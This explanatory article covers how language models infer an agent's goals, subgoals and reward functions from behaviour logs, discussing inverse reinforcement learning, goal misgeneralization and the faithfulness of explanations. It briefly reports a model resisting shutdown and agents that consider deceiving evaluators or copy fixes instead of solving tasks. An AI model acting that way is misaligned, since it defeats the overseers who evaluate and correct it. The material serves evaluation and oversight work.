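# Inferring an agent's subgoals and rewards from its logs with a language model

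## Agents, logs and the things inferred from them

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an account of why an agent acted as it did. Researchers give a model a log of behaviour from a game-playing program, robot, software agent or person, and ask for the reason behind an action, the goal the behaviour was leading to, or a rule that scores outcomes the way the agent seems to.

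People were inferring each other's goals from behaviour long before language models existed, and psychologists have called the underlying ability theory of mind since 1978. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* that a person has privileged access to their own mental states, while everyone else has to infer them from what the person does or expresses. They also separate desires, which need not involve any commitment, from intentions, which are choices with commitment and usually come with concrete actions. The everyday word "wants" covers both. Saying that a program "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its behaviour reliably leads there.

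### An agent in a maze

An agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them toward some outcome. Definitions written for current AI are narrower. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts in complex environments to achieve goals with limited human input. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds that it runs in a loop and uses tools such as web browsers. The wider definition is more useful here because researchers apply the same methods to people and to small neural networks that play games and have no language.

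One such network plays in a maze of keys and chests, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used to study agents that learn the wrong objective. An agent that comes across a key adds it to its inventory. If it then comes across a chest, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent earns reward for every chest it opens and nothing for the keys themselves. Suppose the log of one run, meaning one complete attempt at a level, contains these two entries:

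- Step 14: key one square to the east; closed chest four squares to the north; inventory empty. Action: move east.
- Step 15: one key in the inventory.

The description of the surroundings at step 14 is an observation, the information the agent receives at that moment. The move east is an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). The state is the full situation of the environment, and an observation may reveal only part of it. In a trained agent the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can read a goal directly from its millions of numbers.

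Logs vary widely in content. For an agent built on a language model, Dubois and colleagues include in the log the agent's instructions, responses, written reasoning, tool calls and their results, as well as details such as timestamps and error codes. Such a run can take a handful of steps or thousands. At the other extreme, a log may be only a list of actions, with some missing.

A goal is a state that the agent's behaviour leads towards, and a subgoal is an intermediate state on the way. When the agent picks up a key, the event in the log is the same whether the agent is collecting keys or trying to open a chest. Holding the key is the goal if the agent collects keys, but a subgoal if it is trying to open a chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same maze, describes keys as having only instrumental value under the training goal.

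A reward function expresses the same difference in numbers. It gives each state or action a score, and the working assumption is that the agent maximises the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next move, r₂ the reward from the one after, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Take γ = 0.9 and consider the agent at step 14. Fetching the key takes one move and walking from there to the chest takes five more, so the chest opens on the sixth. If only chests pay, one point each, this plan is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while walking straight to the chest without a key is worth nothing. If keys pay a point as well, the plan is worth about 1.59. Both reward functions recommend the move east, so seeing the agent make that move does nothing to separate them. (Researchers have proved much more general results of this kind.)

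More of the log might help show which goal the agent has, depending on the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests, so it behaves nearly the same as one that values opening chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-collector tends to make long detours. An observer who has logs only from levels with 3 keys and 10 chests can read many of them and still learn little about the agent's goal.

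The ambiguity matters because an agent's stated goal, the task as written in its instructions, can differ from its objective, which is what its behaviour aims at. Langosco and colleagues make a closely related distinction between the "intended objective", the reward used in training, and the "behavioral objective", the reward the agent appears to optimise.

### Three requests

The annotator is the language model that reads the log. It can receive three kinds of request about the maze, and the two readings of the log lead to different answers to each.

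| Request | Answer if the agent is after chests | Answer if the agent is after keys |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | "It moved east to get a key, which it needs for the chest to the north." | "It moved east because a key was there, and it takes any key it can reach." |
| What goal or subgoal? | Goal: open the chest. Subgoal: hold a key. | Goal: hold as many keys as possible. |
| What reward? | 1 point per chest opened, 0 for anything else. | 1 point per key picked up and 1 point per chest opened. |

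A request for a reason concerns a single step, and the answer is a rationale, a written reason for the action. Zhang and colleagues ask for rationales about simulated search-and-rescue teams, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. In their example of an ambiguous moment, as with the key in the maze, one action fits two strategies. The engineer heads east, which is consistent both with exploring every room before clearing any rubble and with clearing rubble as soon as possible. The two strategies would differ only in the engineer's next move.

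A question about an agent's goal covers the whole run, or as much of it as the log preserves. Computer scientists call the formal version of this task goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as a description of how the environment works, its initial state, a finite list of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions, possibly with some missing. The recogniser ranks the candidates or assigns each a probability. The paper's prompt gives a language model all of this information and asks it to score each candidate between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to 1, then name the top candidate or candidates and explain its reasoning. For the maze, an annotator might return 0.8 for "open the chest" and 0.2 for "collect keys". A fixed list makes the answers easy to grade, but if the true goal is missing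 from it, every possible answer is wrong. An open question avoids this problem, but its answers are harder to grade.

A reward function is the strongest claim, because it also scores situations that the log never reached. Inferring one from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, within an evolutionary search that improves them against recordings of expert behaviour. People can read this code and run it on a maze the agent has never entered. The two reward functions in the table agree on step 14 but differ on a level where all the chests are open and five keys remain.

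### What people do with the answers

One use is explaining agents to the people who work alongside them, who may know nothing about machine learning. A good explanation should help its reader predict what the agent will do. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 29 participants, who predicted a search-and-rescue agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations from their proposed method as with no explanation.

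The answers also serve as training data. An agent told to find a supplier below a price cap might compare seven suppliers and return one just above the cap. Most training pipelines would discard this failed run. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write a new instruction that the run does satisfy, which makes the run a correct demonstration of a different task. A hindsight label is a goal or reason attached to a run after it has ended. In the maze, a run that ended with three keys and no open chests could carry the label "collect three keys".

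Written reasons can help predict people too. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) took records of what US Supreme Court justices, British prime ministers, podcast hosts and Reddit users had said in conversation, and used a language model to add possible reasoning behind each remark. A model, usually the same one, then used the expanded records as examples when predicting what each person would say next.

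The remaining use is checking what an agent is trying to achieve. Tests of AI agents usually report only success or failure, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that this discards the most important evidence. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug or copied the repair from the project's version history. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. Evaluators therefore turn to the logs. Dubois and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to paste a log into a chatbot and ask why the agent failed or where it departed from a known solution.

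Checking can extend over a whole course of training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses a language model to find out what another model's training was rewarding. The language model reads the responses that successive saved versions of the other model gave to the same prompts, and names the trends. In one case study, the method found an unintended incentive toward growing permissiveness in discussing illegal acts.

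What counts as a good answer differs between these uses. "Collect three keys" is a sound hindsight label if the agent collected three keys, even if it was pursuing a different goal. An explanation for a co-worker can simplify a lot and still help. A safety check fails if the annotator names the wrong objective, even if the answer reads well.

### Plausible and faithful

The agent produced the behaviour, and the annotator produces the account of it. The annotator normally has no access to the agent's internals, such as the numbers in its network or the computation that turned an observation into a move. This has a practical advantage, since a method that needs only states and actions works on any agent. However, Zhang and colleagues, whose method is of this type, acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the explanations represent the agent's actual decision process. The log of a language-model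 agent often includes the agent's own written reasoning, which can show signs of intent before the agent acts. That helps, but the reasoning is still text that the agent produced, and reading it is different from inspecting the computation.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on earlier definitions to distinguish two terms that help describe this problem. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can have either property without the other. The paper illustrates this with a case close to the annotator's situation, in which a separate text generator, trained on written explanations, comments on another model's decisions. The generator's output will tend to be plausible, but nothing ensures that it is faithful.

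Suppose that training has taught the agent from step 14 to head for any key in view, whether or not a chest is in sight. The annotator writes, "It moved east to get a key, which it needs for the chest to the north." This rationale is wrong, even though there is a chest to the north, the chest does need a key, and the agent did get one. The chest had no influence on the move, and the agent would have gone east even if the chest had not been in the maze. A reader who trusted the rationale would also wrongly expect the agent to stop gathering keys once the chests were open.

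An explanation that sounds absurd can also be accurate. Langosco and colleagues occasionally saw an agent spend the rest of a run trying to reach the keys drawn in its own inventory display. "The agent is chasing a picture of a key in the corner of the screen" would have been a fair description of those runs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of events. A person reasons from a situation to an action, but an annotator already knows both and writes something to connect them. The result is a rationalisation, and many different rationalisations can fit the same action. In their example, a person in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would explain ordering water equally well, while "I like orange juice" explains why the person chose juice. The better reason is still a guess, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their method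 recovers what the person really thought.

An annotator's explanations of its own answers raise the same doubt. In Gusmão and colleagues' prompt, the model scores the candidate goals before it writes its explanation, so the explanation cannot have guided the scores. The output therefore contains two unverified accounts, one of the agent's goals and one of the annotator's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully they read it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The search-and-rescue study partly supports this. Participants could not reliably spot invented facts, and in interviews some said they had liked an explanation that did not match the agent's strategy as much as the alternative, or more, because it might have been true of some other agent. Jacovi and Goldberg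 worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasons.

The stakes are similar when judging whether an AI system is safe. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a model that sometimes resisted being shut down, and attributes this apparent self-preservation to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The researchers supported this explanation with an experiment in which the resistance vanished once they changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority.

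Most tests of faithfulness are similarly indirect. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers rely on proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and its results can change from one task or model to the next.

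## Why a log does not settle the goal, and what a language model adds

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with an agent that already behaves well and looks for a reward function that makes its behaviour optimal, or nearly so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function first and then trains an agent on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem and gave three algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

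The observer needs to know where each action leads from each state, and needs either the agent's whole policy or a set of recorded runs. A candidate reward passes if, in every state, the action the agent takes is worth at least as much as any other action available there. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

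R lists the reward for each state. Multiplying it by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the discounted total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The expression therefore compares the total expected after the agent's own choice with the total expected after action a, and the first must never be lower.

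Usually, a great many reward functions pass this test. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

The simplest reward consistent with the log is zero everywhere. If nothing in the maze earns a reward, all moves are equally good, including the move east at step 14, so no log can rule this reward out. The log also leaves the scale of the rewards open, but this is less of a problem because doubling every reward changes no decision, much as listing prices in cents instead of dollars changes no purchase.

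A less obvious family of rewards comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied as a way to guide agents in training with extra rewards. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. On each move the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

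[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the matching term in the third, and so on. After n moves, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless run, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero. If the run ends, the term is zero because the definition requires Φ to be zero in the final state. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every plan from the same start shifts by the same amount, so the shift doesn't change which plan is best.

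In the maze, let the original reward be one point per chest, let Φ be the number of keys the agent holds, and keep γ at 0.9. The shaped reward gives 0.9 for picking up a first key and subtracts 0.1 for each move the agent makes while carrying it. Opening the chest earns nothing, because losing the key's potential cancels the point for the chest. From step 14, the agent earns 0.9 for the key and then loses about 0.31, after discounting, over four moves of carrying it, for a total of about 0.59. The plan is worth exactly the same under the original reward. In every maze, an agent that maximised the shaped reward would behave just like one that maximised the original, provided that it loses a full point for each key still in hand at the end of a run. Yet anyone reading the shaped reward would probably conclude that the agent likes keys and is indifferent to chests.

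Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, shaping and changes of unit are the only changes to a reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The key-collector's reward, one point per key and one per chest, is not a shaped version of the chest-opener's, so an observer can tell the two agents apart in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what an observer with unlimited data still cannot learn about the rewards of different kinds of agent. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, if the mistakes follow a known pattern. In the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus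 the value of the best action, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer. Worse mistakes are less frequent under this model, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much value it loses. The observer still cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, or by any change that keeps the average reward for each action in each state the same.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward with the same best policy is enough for a second agent to perform well in the same maze, but it may not work in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the learned reward could have any value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Safety checks often face this problem because evaluators want to know what an agent would do in conditions they have not tested.

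Even when an observer knows a competent agent's rewards, the agent's past behaviour only narrows down what it will do in new situations, because the observer does not know what the agent believes about causes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this and gives the example of a medical AI that has learned how well two treatments work, then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two possible internal models fit everything the observer has seen so far. Under one, the average outcome for these patients is 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second. Under the other, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI would choose the opposite treatment.

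Most researchers have dealt with reward ambiguity by adding a rule for picking one candidate reward. Ng and Russell suggested picking the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to deal with degenerate rewards, and it picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. These rules give a single answer, but nothing in the log justifies them.

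### Agents that may be bad at pursuing their goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is good at achieving its goals or fails in a known way. People often don't fit this assumption, and neither do many AI agents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

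At least three accounts of the maze agent now produce identical behaviour:

- The agent earns a point per chest, and its planner always finds the best plan.
- The agent loses a point per chest, and its planner always chooses the worst plan available.
- Nothing has any value for the agent, and its planner outputs these moves whatever the reward.

The planner in the second account is −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Giving it the reward −R yields p(R), the behaviour of the competent agent. The planner in the third account ignores its input, so every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. Watching the agent for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what the agent would do in every state, and the observer still cannot tell which account is right.

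Choosing the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not show whether the agent likes chests, hates them or wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any account that reproduces the behaviour contains enough information to generate the policy, so no account can be much shorter than the policy itself. The account in which the agent wants nothing is just the policy plus a reward of zero, so it is always among the shortest. The account in which the agent hates chests is only a couple of minus signs longer than the one in which it likes them.

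They also argue, without a proof, that the account most people would accept is longer than these, because it has to specify which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person can change their mind about them. The theorem covers only programming languages in which basic operations such as negation are short to write, so it does not rule out inventing a language in which the right account is the shortest program.

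The observer lacks "normative assumptions", Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. People must share many of them, because they often agree about each other's motives.

A hand of poker shows how much the inference depends on these assumptions. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. These two rewards are exact opposites, but calling makes sense under both. If Alice were a program, reading her code might show which reward she had, as long as the variables meant what their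 names suggest. Watching her play other hands would also help, but an observer would need assumptions about people to interpret those too.

### Kasparov's bad move

Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. An algorithm given only the moves lacks the context that distinguishes the two cases.

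Armstrong then proposed that language models could supply what is missing, because they have learned from text in which people constantly describe and explain each other's behaviour. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had moved a queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When told that Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, but when told that he was playing his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

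This was an informal test, and the second prompt nearly contained the answer, since it mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play. The queen move was the same both times, so the difference between the answers came entirely from the context and from what GPT-3 had learned about champions, prize money and parents.

Armstrong acknowledged that a language model works only with descriptions. It may write fluently about human flourishing without meaning what people mean by the phrase, and it may extend the idea badly to situations that nobody has yet described. Readers of the proposal raised other problems:

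- The model needs to receive the reward in words, while an algorithm that maximises it needs a function that returns numbers. (GRACE's approach of having the model write the reward as code is one way round this.)
- A person's true reward is probably complex and hard to describe, so the model would be working far from anything in its training text.
- Text that infers a goal from an action is rare, and often inaccurate or incomplete.

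One reader suggested that the model instead predict behaviour from each candidate reward, and that the observer keep the rewards whose predictions matched what the person did. Behaviour is easier to put into words than goals are. Several rewards could still match, but the reader hoped that more varied behaviour would narrow them down.

### How much the prior decides

An annotator, then, brings a prior to the log: expectations about what agents usually want and how well they usually pursue it. Bayes' rule describes how a prior ought to combine with evidence:

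P(goal | log) ∝ P(log | goal) × P(goal)

Language models do not necessarily reason this way, but the rule shows roughly how much each part should affect the answer. Suppose an annotator is initially 80% confident that the maze agent is after chests and gives the other 20% to keys. Both goals predict the move east at step 14, so reading about that move should leave the annotator's confidence at its prior value of 80%.

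Suppose the log continues into a level where all the chests are open and five keys remain. Suppose also that a chest-opener would pick up a given spare key one time in ten, and a key-collector nine times in ten. After one pickup, the annotator's confidence in chests should fall from 80% to about 31%, and after a second to about 5%. Two pickups are enough to overturn a moderate prior, but an annotator that started at 99.9% would still be at 92.5%.

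The figures of one in ten and nine in ten are also assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a behaviour given a reward is undefined until someone specifies how likely different planners are. The result therefore depends on the annotator's expectations about both what agents want and how competent they are.

This prior is most useful when the agent is a person, or behaves like one, in a situation that people often write about. It lets the annotator dismiss explanations that no amount of data could exclude, such as the champion who is trying to lose or the maze agent that hates chests. The prior is much less well supported for AI agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. An observer can assume that a dog wants food and infer from its actions where it believes the food is. With a language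 model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same actions.

The prior can also strongly favor the wrong goal. Games and stories contain many keys that open things, so an annotator is likely to label the maze agent's goal as getting a key for the chest, whatever the agent learned. It is unlikely to suggest that the agent is chasing the pictures of keys in its own inventory display, as some of Langosco and colleagues' agents did. If the annotator's input also includes the agent's instructions, it is even more likely to name the stated goal. When the log fits that goal and another equally well, the annotator may just repeat the instructions, and an evaluator could mistake the repetition for confirmation. Gaps in the log make this more likely, since the missing entries may have been evidence against the prior.

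### Changing the maze

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings can rely less on a prior. Amin and Singh give the example of a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The observer can tell which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y has some reward, and the distances give an idea of how much.

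They prove that if an experimenter can decide where every action leads, the number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay or switch within each pair. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, so seven rounds are enough to find the best of 100 states. A similar tournament finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent can then stay put or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from the worst to the best. Each new experiment halves the uncertainty about all these rewards at once.

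Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They therefore recommend choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

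Their guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and keeps the same reward throughout. It also sets aside the possibility that the agent values everything equally, which no experiment can rule out. Finally, it assumes that the reward depends only on a single state. This excludes potential shaping, since a shaped reward generally depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters.

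Other interventions may reveal things that new walls cannot. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports near-perfect success at inferring agents' motivations in a navigation task, but less than 50% at inferring their belief systems. It suggests asking agents to justify their choices, or making them compete and negotiate so that they can't easily behave neutrally.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result hold for agents built on language models. One of their experiments is close to the one that the maze of keys and chests calls for. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but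 the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs.

The runs with the door could never have revealed this attraction to keys, but the new runs do not explain it. An agent that places a small value on keys could behave in much the same way as one that values only the goal square but is easily distracted. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which is a sensible reading because they had told the agent to reach the goal square, but it is also a normative assumption.

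## Asking a language model why an action was taken

The simplest question to ask an annotator is why the agent took a particular action. The question fits on one line, but the rest of the prompt takes most of the work to write, because the annotator relies on its prior for anything the prompt leaves unspecified.

### What goes into the prompt

Logs from games and robots are mostly numbers, so researchers first turn them into something a language model can read. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use captioners, small rule-based programs that write a sentence for each observation and each action. A caption might be "The agent faces a locked door, and a key lies to its left." Language models handle sentences well, and a person can check them against the game, but sentences take up more space. In the search-and-rescue game that Zhang and colleagues use, a full description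 of one observation takes about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while rows of ones and zeros take about 440. The person who writes the captioner also chooses what the captions include, which limits what the annotator can infer. If the captions for the maze left out the inventory display, no annotator could work out that the agent was chasing the pictures of keys inside it.

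In recordings of people using computers, the raw record of a click contains only its coordinates. The system in *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to name the button or menu that the person clicked. The model receives a screenshot from before the click, an image that highlights the clicked area and, when there is one, a screenshot from afterwards. A window that opens after a click is good evidence of which button the person pressed, but much weaker evidence of why.

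The prompt also needs the rules of the environment. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed north and south in their game, and that language models wrongly treated rubble as blocking the agents' way. They correct both mistakes in their description of the game. But describing the game as search and rescue will also bias the model towards explaining the agents' actions as attempts to rescue people, so Zhang and colleagues tell it to explain the policy of a neural network and not to make up a rationale of its own.

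How much of the log to show the annotator depends on the question. A single observation and action keep the prompt short, but they often fit several goals, as the move east in the maze did. Earlier steps show what the agent has already tried, and runs from other levels can reveal habits that aren't visible in a single run. Later steps may show where the agent was heading, but the agent didn't know them when it acted, and an annotator that knows the outcome may write a reason to fit it.

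Most prompts include the action and ask for the reason. SynthesizeMe (Zhu et al.) is an exception. A language model sees only the context, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which of two options a person preferred. The method keeps the reasoning only if the prediction is correct. The model can't work backwards from the answer because it hasn't seen it. However, the method suits a choice between two options better than open-ended behaviour, where a prediction will rarely match the action exactly.

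The format of the answer depends on who will use it. A sentence or two is enough for a co-worker, while a training program needs fixed fields that software can read. People who review many runs need a way to check claims. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a model to find patterns across a batch of runs and support its main observations with short quotations, each with the run's identifier. The quotations come from summaries of the runs, so checking them would not catch a mistake in a summary.

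### A decision tree as evidence

Zhang and colleagues add something to the prompt that the log does not contain, a simplified copy of the agent's policy. The copy is a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. They look for the tree π̂ that best matches the agent's policy π*:

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} E_{s\*,a\*∼π\*}[L(s\*, a\*, π)]

Π is the set of allowed trees, s\* and a\* are states and actions sampled from the agent's behaviour, and L is a penalty for disagreeing with the agent.

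A tree trained only on the agent's own runs would be fragile, because one wrong move could take it into a state the agent never visits, where it has no training data and would make more mistakes. DAgger, a training algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the tree act, adding the states it reaches and the agent's choice in each to the training data, and training the tree again. This requires running the agent in states that the original log may not contain, so an observer with only a finished log could still train a tree, but not with DAgger.

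To explain a move, the method starts at the top of the tree and answers each question for the current state until it reaches an action. These questions and answers form the decision path. A template turns each question and its answer into a short sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and the list of sentences goes into the prompt with the action and three worked examples. The prompt presents the list as the features that the agent looked at, although they are actually the features that the tree used.

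The path can distinguish between strategies that lead to the same move. If an engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble, its path consists mostly of questions about which rooms it has explored. If rubble is in view but none of the questions in the path are about it, the annotator can reasonably conclude that the engineer is ignoring the rubble.

In the maze, a tree copied from a key-collector might send the agent east because a key is there, while a tree copied from a chest-opener might also check whether a closed chest is in view. However, training rewards the tree only for matching the agent's actions. If the data came entirely from levels where the two agents behave alike, training would not favour a tree that tests the right conditions over one that doesn't, and the prompt would be as ambiguous as the actions themselves.

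### The search-and-rescue test

The engineer and the medic work in a grid of 20 rooms. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the true reason for every move. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and treat victims as they find them. "Search" agents explore every room first. "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

The annotators were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all from 2023 or earlier and far weaker than today's models. Each received a prompt with either the decision path, a sample of raw state-action pairs, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current observation and action.

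A human expert graded GPT-4's explanations. Each score is based on 20 samples, half from the medic and half from the engineer. In each cell below, the first number is the share of explanations that identified the agent's strategy, and the second is the share that identified its specific target, such as the room it was heading for. "Ambiguous" moves fit both search and rescue.

| Agent and situation | Decision path | Raw pairs | No behaviour information |
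|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, target further off | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Rescue, target one step away | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Search, target further off | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Search, target one step away | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.90 |
| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
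| Fixed route | 0.80 / – | 0.05 / – | 0.00 / – |

The biggest difference is on ambiguous moves by search agents, where GPT-4 named the right strategy 18 times out of 20 when given the decision path and never when given raw pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 defaulted to rescuing as the explanation whenever the evidence allowed it. This default helps explain why it did fairly well on ambiguous rescue moves with no behaviour information. Testing only rescue agents could have made the default look like an ability to infer strategy from behaviour.

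The path method was much better at identifying an agent's strategy than its target. For search agents with a distant target, it identified the strategy 90% of the time and the target only 25%. When a search agent was one step from its target, both other prompts identified the target more often than the path method did. Raw pairs also did slightly better for rescue agents with a distant target, at 75% against 70%, but that is a difference of one explanation out of 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paths for rescue agents are harder to interpret because they mix questions about rubble with questions about unexplored rooms.

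A path also contains little information about what the agent will do after reaching its current target. When GPT-4 used its own explanation to predict the next move of a rescue agent one step from its target, it was right 40% of the time with the path and 75% with raw pairs. For fixed agents, the figures were 40% and 65%. GPT-4 detected in the raw pairs that these fixed agents moved north and south but never identified why, so a correct prediction does not guarantee a correct reason.

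Explanations written from the path contained the fewest invented facts. Those written from raw pairs sometimes contained more than those written without any behaviour information, apparently because GPT-4 answered more cautiously when it had little information.

Some of the advantage may come from how Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompts. They described the path in sentences and included a reminder that the agent might not be acting optimally, but they gave the raw pairs as rows of ones and zeros without that reminder. The worked examples may also have misled the annotator. An expert wrote them without knowing the agent's strategy, and one example from a search agent attributes a move to nearby rubble even though three rooms were still unexplored. That example appeared both in the prompts with raw pairs and in those with no behaviour information. But the path prompt's example from a search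 agent also mentions rubble as the target, and the path method still scored 0.90, so the examples are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

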